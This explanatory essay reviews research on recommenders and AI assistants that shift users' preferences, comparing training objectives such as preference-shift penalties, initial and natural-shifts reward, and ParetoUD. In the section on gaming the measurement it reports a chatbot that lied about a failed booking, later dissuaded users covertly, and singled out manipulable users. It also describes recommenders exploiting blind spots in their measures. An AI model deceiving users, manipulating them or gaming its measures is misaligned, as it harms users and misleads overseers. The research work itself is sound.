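*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to penalize recommenders for shifting users' preferences. Before releasing a new recommender, a company would predict how it would change users' preferences and compare the prediction with changes the company trusts. If the two differ too much, the company can penalize the difference when training the recommender.

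### Learning how preferences move

The method starts from a log of what a site showed each user and what the user picked. The log doesn't contain preferences, so the method has to infer them. It represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the item they pick as a vector xₜ of the same dimension. Engagement is the dot product xₜ·uₜ, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The designers also have to assume a choice model, a rule for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use one in which an item's chance is proportional to its share of the feed times exp(β xₜ·uₜ), where a higher β means the user picks favorites more consistently.

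The prediction then takes three steps:

1. Train a neural network on the log. It reads what a user has seen and picked so far and outputs a guess about their preferences. The choice model turns the guess into a prediction of the next pick, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
2. Simulate the new recommender. It chooses a feed, the network and the choice model produce a pick, and both go into the user's history before the next round.
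3. Repeat the simulation many times and average the results.

This forecast starts from current users, whose preferences the old recommender may already have changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore add two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender, which is the estimate a counterfactual reward function needs.

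### Safe shifts and their price

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", ways preferences could develop that they are willing to trust, and treat any departure from them as a warning, without trying to say which changes are good. The crudest safe shift keeps the user's initial preferences fixed. The other is the natural shift, meaning how preferences would develop if the user could see everything on offer and no feed steered them. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers approximate the natural shift with a recommender that shows content at random. Random content still influences people, since it introduces them to things they would never have looked for.

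The distance between the actual course of preferences and a safe one, ūₜ, is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·ūₜ].

The distance between a user's actual preferences and the safe ones is calculated from the items the user picked under the new recommender. It is the value of those items under the actual preferences minus their value under the safe preferences. The training objective is actual engagement, minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences, minus ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones.

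In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, tastes are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item. Suppose a user's taste starts at 130° and would drift to 80° under random feeds, while a recommender could move it to 270°. Wherever her taste settles, the feed then matches it.

| Her taste and her feed | Engagement now | Same item, initial taste | Same item, natural taste | Sum |
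|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 1 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| 80° | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.64 |
| 130° | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.64 |

Engagement alone doesn't distinguish the three outcomes. A taste at 270° is 1.77 from her initial taste and 1.98 from her natural one, so the penalty for moving her there is large.

Multiplying out the objective shows that it is a weighted average:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × actual engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences.

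The experiments weight the three terms equally, which amounts to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each. Even with the penalty, the recommender is therefore still rewarded for a third of any engagement it gains by changing someone's preferences.

The objective also gives the agent a reason to steer people toward tastes they never had and wouldn't have acquired on their own. If it could move the reader to 105° and serve her matching content, it would score 2.81, more than for leaving her at 130° or letting her drift to 80°. Path-specific training removes this kind of incentive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, warning that a system trained only to stay near initial preferences would try to keep people from changing.

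### What the simulation found

Real users never reveal their true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes are points on a circle. The recommender chooses among six feeds, each centered on a different part of the circle. At each step, users predict the coming feeds from the current one and tend to adopt tastes they expect those feeds to satisfy. Users start near 130°, but their choices are most consistent when their tastes are near 80° or, more strongly, 270°. Consistent users engage more, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving users to 270°.

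The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 simulated users with ten steps each and tested them on another 2,500. The networks predicted users' next preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the simulation's true rules. They also reproduced how the preferences of 1,000 users would drift under random feeds. A moderately wrong choice model had little effect on accuracy, but a worse one lowered it. The networks were somewhat less accurate at estimating what a past user would have wanted under a different recommender.

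Carroll and colleagues then compared four recommenders, first letting them train directly on the simulated users. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 runs. The published sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
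| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender herded users into one region of the circle. They engaged more than under the other recommenders, but with items that would have had negative value under their original tastes. Measured by the sum, the unpenalized recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the long-horizon recommender with the penalty.

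These gaps overstate the penalty's benefit, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Plots of users' tastes are better evidence, and they show that tastes stayed much closer to the initial and natural courses. The penalty cut engagement by 30%, which left the long-horizon recommender below the myopic one on the measure that companies usually care about.

The distance formula can also give a negative value, which acts as a bonus instead of a penalty. For the long-horizon recommender with the penalty, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because its feeds suited users' old tastes better than their current ones.

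A company can't normally train on people's true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with the learned model in place of the users. They also used that model to estimate each recommender's score.

| Long-horizon recommender | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
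| Penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender lost very little performance when it was trained against the learned model, and the estimates always ranked the penalized recommenders above the others. But they rated the recommenders that manipulated people much too favorably. For the recommender in the first row, the two distances add up to 16.2 under the true preferences but only 7.8 under the learned model, so the model underestimated the shift by about half.

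### Charging for influence or ignoring it

Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues ran the other team's method, but the earlier example of news and outrage posts lets us compare the two. News draws 4 clicks from the reader. Outrage posts harden her views and then draw 9, though they would draw only 3 if her views had not changed. If clicks measure engagement and news is the safe course, outrage has a distance of 6 (9 minus 3).

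A path-specific agent sends news. If an agent is instead penalized for preference shifts with a total weight of ν, outrage scores 9 − 6ν, so the agent sends news only if ν is above 5/6. The experiments used a weight of 2/3, which gives outrage a score of 5, so the penalized agent would send outrage.

The penalty is supposed to prevent the side effect that path-specific training misses when outrage would draw 5 clicks even from the reader's usual self. But the penalized score for outrage is now 9 − 4ν, which falls below the 4 for news only if ν is above 1.25. At any weight above 1, actual engagement counts against the recommender. With a weight of 1.5, sending news would score 4 if she were her usual self but 5 if her views had hardened so that she clicked only twice, so the recommender would gain by putting her off the news.

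A distance based on engagement works better for detecting preference shifts than for penalizing them. The myopic recommender in the simulation had no incentive to prepare users for later steps, yet the formula gave it a distance of about 3.7 from both safe courses. A company that checked only for incentives would have missed this.

To catch side effects in training, designers can measure the change in preferences directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a measure called bounded influence, which is the distance at each step between the preferences expected under the new policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The paper limits both the distance at any one step and the total over all steps.

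Suppose hardened views are 3 units away from the reader's usual ones. A penalty of 2 clicks per unit reduces the score for outrage from 9 to 3, so the agent sends news, regardless of how many clicks outrage would have drawn if she had kept her usual views. But if outrage drew 50 clicks, the agent would send it despite the penalty. Limiting the shift to 2 units would rule out outrage at any number of clicks, though the agent could still shift her views by up to 2 units without penalty, including through manipulation.

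Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without experiments. Their formula compares expected preferences, so it could assign zero distance to a policy that is equally likely to push a reader to the left or to the right.

Penalizing preference shifts also discourages welcome ones. A tutoring system with a path-specific objective gets no credit when a pupil becomes interested in mathematics, but a system penalized for every change in her preferences has a reason to choose the lesson that leaves her as bored as before. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing such a system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. More generally, penalties for change favor the status quo. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026)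 uses a mathematical model to show how assistants that pull people toward their recorded values can leave a society maladapted when its circumstances change.

### Gaming the measurement

A recommender penalized for its estimated effect on people can raise its score by finding feeds whose effect the learned model underestimates. The penalized recommender in the simulation shows no sign of this, since its true score was slightly higher than the estimate. But it had only six feeds to choose from, while a chatbot can phrase a reply in countless ways.

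*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes a chatbot that tries to book a trip with a booking tool that fails. Trained on simulated users' ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. A penalty on preference shifts has the same weakness as this filter, because training favors whatever harm the penalty or filter misses.

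The same study found that when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. If each of those users' preferences shifted by 10 points and nobody else's did, the average shift across all users would be only 0.2 points. A penalty therefore has to use estimates for individual users, which are the hardest to get right.

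Designers can reduce the risk of gaming by measuring preference shifts without training on the result. They would lose the automatic correction, but training would put no pressure on the recommender to exploit the measure's blind spots. Some of that pressure would return if they compared many candidates and released the one with the lowest measured shift.

### Varied data and real people

The method depends on the choice model because many preferences could explain the same clicks. If someone clicks on celebrity news out of habit and the choice model treats every click as a sign of liking, the estimate will show a growing taste for celebrity news.

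It also needs data from varied recommenders. Half of the simulated log came from a recommender that picked concentrated feeds at random, and the other half came from one that, 80% of the time, showed the even mix of content that defines the natural shift. Ordinary logs are less helpful, because a site that knows someone likes thrillers keeps showing them thrillers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes the resulting problem as an old one in economics. When people repeat a choice, the first choice may have changed their tastes, or they may have liked that sort of thing all along.

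Experiments can separate the two explanations by randomizing what people see. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) provides a toolkit for such experiments and tests it on comics readers. The study found that preferences changed during use, and changed differently in heavy and light readers. Readers who chose for themselves were more often satisfied in hindsight than those served by a standard algorithm, although the algorithm's recommendations got higher ratings on average.

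An experiment on X's feed complicates the idea of a natural baseline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their positions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but didn't change their party loyalties. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

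Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. If X estimated its influence by predicting how a long-standing user's views would develop from today under a chronological feed, it would find almost none, because the algorithm helped choose the accounts in that feed. To find it, X would have to start the baseline on the user's first day, as Carroll and colleagues try to do with their backward-looking networks. People had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

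The timing of the measurement matters too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen for engagement made readers feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading than posts in chronological order did. Whether these feelings last is unclear.

Researchers also simulate users with language models, which is easier than recruiting people, but these simulations don't necessarily measure preferences. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a persona and a memory, then tracks how varied their feeds are and how concentrated the recommender's internal codes become. Both measures describe what the system offers, and a user's feed can narrow without their tastes narrowing.

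*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in real people who talked to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers did not train the model on people's reactions, so the trial does not test whether such training would lead a model to seek influence over people.

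In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than it did with the distant versions. A penalty based on how engaging people found the model would have shrunk while their attachment grew.

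## Comparing objectives when preferences change

The designer of an objective for a system that changes people must decide which of a person's ratings count. The methods described so far use the ratings a person gives at the start, the ratings they would have given without the system, or the ratings they give along the way. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues use one model to work out what a system would do under eight such choices in the same few cases. Each choice either leads to objectionable influence in some case or permits the system to do almost nothing.

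### Dynamic-reward processes

A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, has states, actions, one reward function and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward process, the rule also gives the probability of the person's next cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function, as in Bob's case.

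The model separates the time of an event from the standpoint of the person rating it. For example, natural Bob has a view about what the system should show him after a conversion, though he would no longer hold that view by then. A designer could instead treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either amounts to real-time reward, which is only one of the options, or leaves open which option to choose.

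They also prove that choosing how to score a whole history is the only real obstacle. Once designers have chosen a scoring rule, they can turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function by recording the history in the state and giving the full score as the reward at the last step. This works for any scoring rule, so it doesn't help designers choose one.

The paper opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, while complying would drop a safeguard she set up for this situation.

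Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reachable set of preferences. A set is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of coming to hold it. Each set is used to evaluate the whole sequence of events, including the steps at which the person holds a different one. The conspiracy example is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to expose him to conspiracy theories, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it always to do so. If one policy is best by every reachable set, the process is unambiguous, and the designers can use that policy.

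Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would infer then, so hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs all affect it. By this definition, a woman who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten would seem to have changed her preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather model such factors separately, but they doubt that anyone can separate them all.

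### Eight objectives

The table describes each objective's scoring rule in words and gives the best policy under it in the conspiracy example. Bob starts in his natural state unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | How it scores the outcome | Best policy for Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Expose him, at horizons of three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
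| Final reward | Every step by their preferences at the end | Expose him, even at a horizon of one step | Earlier preferences count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by their preferences at the start | Leave him alone, or keep exposing him if he starts as a believer | Lock-in, and can still reward changing people |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step by the preferences they would have had if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | No improvement on the natural course, and can still reward changing people |
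| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the course of preferences as it would have been | Leave him alone | Often excludes everything except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step only, by current preferences | Leave him alone, or expose him if he is already a believer | Allows clickbait and flattery, and limits planning |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on which Bob they consider correct | Designers have to choose, and it can still reward changing people |
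| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as high as inaction | Leave him alone | Often accepts only inaction |

Current-reward-function optimization and the frozen user model are closest to initial reward, and counterfactual reward functions are closest to natural-shifts reward. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural-shifts reward too, but the match is approximate because path-specific objectives also hold the person's behavior at the baseline.

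Privileged reward covers proposals to serve people's idealized preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can observe these preferences, so designers have to specify them themselves.

A less obvious weakness of myopic reward is that a system using it can be less myopic than it looks. Suppose a video site predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each candidate video, and shows the video with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube optimized session watch time this way in 2016. The site chooses one video at a time, but session length also depends on its later recommendations. If it keeps retraining its predictions on the latest results and choosing by them, it repeats the two steps of a standard long-horizon learning algorithm. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the policy that maximizes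 session length. Real sites also filter and reorder their recommendations, and nobody has measured how much that weakens the effect.

The objectives that discount influence look good in Bob's case, but they do worse in four other small cases for which Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies. These cases involve Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer; a clickbait reader who loses trust after a misleading headline; and a poet and a thirsty man, both described below. Everyone starts with unaltered preferences, and the horizon is at least three steps.

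| Case | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Natural-shifts reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Expose him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Diana | Nudge her | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Clickbait reader | News, then clickbait at the last step | Clickbait at every step | Clickbait at every step | News |
| Reluctant poet | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
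| Thirsty man | Leave him alone | Make him anxious | Make him anxious | Make him anxious |

Initial and natural-shifts reward give the same answer in all five rows. In each case, the person's preferences would stay the same if the system did nothing, so the two objectives use the same ratings. They differ only for people whose preferences would have changed anyway.

### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted the poet example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

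Suppose Derek, while he still has his ambition, rates each step as a poet at 10 and each step outside poetry at 0. These two numbers are illustrative, but the −10 comes from the paper.

| What the assistant does | Ten steps scored by his initial preferences | Ten steps scored by his own ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Makes him a poet and keeps him one | 100 | −100 |

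An assistant scored by Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and rated the poet's life highly. Under real-time reward, the assistant would have turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it leaves Derek alone.

The assistant gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry, which results from the life that best fits his ambition and does not affect the score. Even if he rated each step at −1,000, the best policy would be the same, so an objective based on initial preferences can leave someone arbitrarily unhappy by their own later ratings. The zealot who campaigned for a clean river was a different case, because the agent could reach its goal only if her views changed.

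A path-specific objective doesn't necessarily help Derek either, because the result depends on whether the designers thought to protect his motivation. If they class only his attitude to poetry as delicate, the calculation assumes that he becomes a poet who still loves the work, and the assistant gets full credit for that. If they also class his motivation as delicate, the calculation assumes that he never starts writing, and the assistant gains nothing by pushing him.

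One can defend pushing Derek toward poetry, because he knows it may not make him happy and wants it anyway, as people often do when they choose hard lives. Parfit discussed the present-aim theory, on which a person should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones, and initial reward roughly applies that theory to an assistant. Carroll and colleagues label the push undesirable but say that readers may disagree with their labels. It is harder to defend how the best policy continues, because it keeps pressing Derek to write at every step after he has stopped wanting to.

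An assistant that always plans with his current preferences would stop pushing him into poetry once he disliked life as a poet. If he then returned to his old life and ambition, it would push him into poetry again. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to rate the whole period by it.

### When the score leaves out the harm

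The thirsty man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates the outcome −1. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. This outcome scores a perfect 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

Here the system does use the change in his preferences as a means, and initial reward allows this because the change affects what he drinks. A path-specific objective would remove the incentive, because it would assume that he still aims for two and drinks one, whatever the system said to him.

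The clickbait case is a more serious problem for the third option as a whole. Under real-time reward, a system with a long horizon mostly avoids clickbait, because a disillusioned reader gives lower ratings later. Initial reward uses the ratings of a reader who still trusts the site, and that reader prefers clickbait at every step. The reader's loss of trust is a preference shift, so an objective that ignores preference shifts also ignores the cost of losing that trust. Ignoring these shifts removes the system's incentive to make people easier to please, but it also removes the penalty for making them harder to please.

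Designers can again penalize the system for losing trust by leaving trust out of the delicate state, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with users' loyalty to a site. As with loyalty, the drawback is that the system then gains from raising trust by any means that works.

### Lock-in

The objectives that score by earlier preferences leave Bob alone only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, initial reward favors showing him conspiracy theories at every step. Even if he drifts back to his natural state by chance and wants the system to stop, the best policy under initial reward is to expose him again, because the score still comes from the ratings he gave as a believer. Carroll and colleagues note that recording his preferences again periodically may not end the exposure, since a believer who has been seeing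 conspiracy theories will ask for more.

Natural-shifts reward does better here. Without the system, Bob would return to his natural state after one step, so the system would expose him once more and then stop. But if his preferences would have worsened on their own, as with a growing addiction, the objective optimizes for the worsened preferences.

Lock-in can also happen when the starting point is bad but less extreme than Bob's. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that trains on a model of what its user initially approved of. If the user then endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them himself.

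A system can also lock someone in by limiting what they try. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person in a cooking game. The person enjoys particular jobs, such as putting onions in pots or delivering soups on plates, and enjoys a job more after doing it. If the person starts out caring only about plates, a robot scored by those initial preferences has reason to stop them from ever handling an onion, even when handling onions would help the team. After trying onions, the person would spend time on them, which is worth less under the initial preferences. A robot scored by real-time reward would instead block the plates, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy.

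Tomašev and colleagues calculated how much an assistant that does update its record can still hold a person back. In their model, circumstances change at a speed v, and a person adapts to them at a rate w. The assistant pulls the person toward its record of their values with strength α and updates that record at a rate λ. If circumstances change steadily, the person's values trail behind what the circumstances call for by

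(1 + α/λ) × v/w.

Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), the lag is v/w. At the paper's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is 2v/w. If the pull is four times as strong as the default, the lag is 5v/w. Updating the record faster shortens the lag but never removes it.

One proposal is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever someone's values are far from what circumstances call for. This works in the model because the assistant can look up the values that fit, but outside the model people disagree about which values those are. The model also treats every move toward them as an improvement, so it can measure the harm of holding a person back but not the harm of moving them toward the wrong values.

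### Influence that every self accepts

The other objectives either reward influence too freely or try to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow influence without deciding which kinds are legitimate. It has two parts:

- A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every reachable set of preferences gives it at least as high a total score as inaction.
- Among those policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other accepted policy scores higher by one set of preferences without scoring lower by another.

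The test only compares ratings made under the same preferences, so it doesn't need to assume, as real-time reward does, that a person keeps rating on the same scale as their preferences change.

Their example of permitted influence is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to pursue either career or do nothing. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they entered, so no policy is best for every version of Taylor. But all three versions, including the undecided one, agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to push Taylor toward either career and doesn't rank one above the other.

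Such agreement is rare, as Bob's case shows. Natural Bob rates every exposure far below inaction, so any policy that ever exposes him fails the criterion. For the same reason, the trainer is never allowed to nudge Diana. Inaction always passes, since the criterion requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would therefore often recommend inaction in real situations, and that it gives too little guidance on evaluating preference changes.

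The criterion also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, because a policy must be acceptable under every set of preferences the system could bring about. Suppose a tutoring system could talk a pupil into despising mathematics. With those preferences, the pupil would rate the lessons below no lessons at all, so the criterion rules out teaching, even if the system would never use this ability.

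The example of the thirsty man shows that the criterion can also be too loose, because it allows the system to frighten him into aiming for three units. He drinks two units under that policy and one under the other, and two is better than one under every set of preferences. The anxiety is part of having the new preferences, so it lowers both policies' ratings equally under those preferences and doesn't affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another, which the man would need to object to being frightened.

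Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat showing the news as inaction, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the criterion would compare every policy with showing clickbait.

### Welcome influence

Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence on preferences may be the main value of an AI tutor or therapist. Constrained real-time reward rules out this influence by definition. Natural-shifts reward gives a tutor no credit for preferences the pupil would never have formed alone. Initial reward allows a change in preferences only as a means to something the pupil already wants.

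AI systems can already produce changes of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would want a system to be able to do this for Bob. But if he had always been a believer and would have stayed one, a system optimizing initial or natural-shifts reward would have no reason to start the conversation unless he already wanted someone to test his views. ParetoUD would forbid the conversation if Bob, as a believer, preferred silence.

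Philosophers who write about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices, have proposed looser tests. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Diana's nudge passes this test, but so does Bob's conversion. Richard Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to approve both before and after, which rules out both cases. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every reachable set of preferences.

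Pettigrew also argues that someone making a decision that will change them should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Applied to an assistant, this rule could permit Diana's nudge and forbid Bob's conversion, with the right weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that there is no settled way to choose the weights, and that choosing them again for each decision can produce inconsistent plans.

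Objectives that require a person's preferences over time to agree run into difficulty because people often want help against their own later wishes. Alice asked for an assistant that would refuse her. Diana, once she has energy, wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is too tired to want it. Under ParetoUD, a refusal made while tired can block a policy just as a considered plan can, while optimizing initial reward would favor whichever preference came first.

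Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI system could make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect criterion. People already help friends, pupils and patients who are changing, usually in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of whose preferences count. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement. If no action in some area is unambiguously good, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

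This is a reasonable reply to the demand for a perfect formula, but it doesn't solve the engineering problem. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and someone's ratings or rules have to determine what counts as "acceptable" in that score. A teacher who oversteps also faces colleagues, parents and pupils who can object, while a recommender may influence millions of people in ways that none of them can see. Carroll and colleagues add that companies build these systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being, so a company's idea of an acceptable trade-off may differ from its users'.

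### Governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran start from the premise that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In *Constructive Alignment*, they propose that designers stop trying to remove it and instead set conditions on how a system may change people. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of the interaction, but only through policies that meet five conditions. One is the limit on how far and how fast preferences may shift. The other four are:

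- Inner coherence: the system should not create lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person should not look back on what happened and prefer a readily available alternative.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind a person's preferences should not grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to choose later.

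Unlike ratings alone, the extra conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Kanwal and Tran record people's beliefs separately from their preferences, so the condition on factual errors can block Bob's conversion while permitting Diana's nudge, which misleads nobody. It would also permit the conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories. But it does not block influence that involves no false beliefs, such as their example of recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend.

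On its own, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the believer looks back on his conversion with approval. It protects Derek if he is still an unhappy poet at the end. But if the assistant stops influencing him just before the end and his ambition returns, he may endorse the whole period. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead ask for endorsement over a stretch of time, which would make this kind of manipulation harder.

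Inner coherence seems to favor Diana's trainer if she has a standing goal of getting fit. The condition measures how much her wants and goals disagree, and exercise reduces that disagreement. But the disagreement would shrink just as much if the trainer persuaded her to give up the goal and enjoy the couch. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to yield to deeper commitments when the two conflict, but the formula measures only the size of the conflict, not which side changed.

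The framework leaves designers to decide how to separate the layers of preference, how to measure factual error, and how much conflict, regret and influence to tolerate. Kanwal and Tran present these as open research questions and suggest stricter requirements for systems that have more influence. If designers allow no influence, the limit on preference shifts has nearly the same effect as constrained real-time reward, which leaves many systems with no option but inaction. If they allow enough influence for a good teacher to change a pupil's life, a persuasive system can use the same allowance, and designers must rely on the other conditions to stop it.
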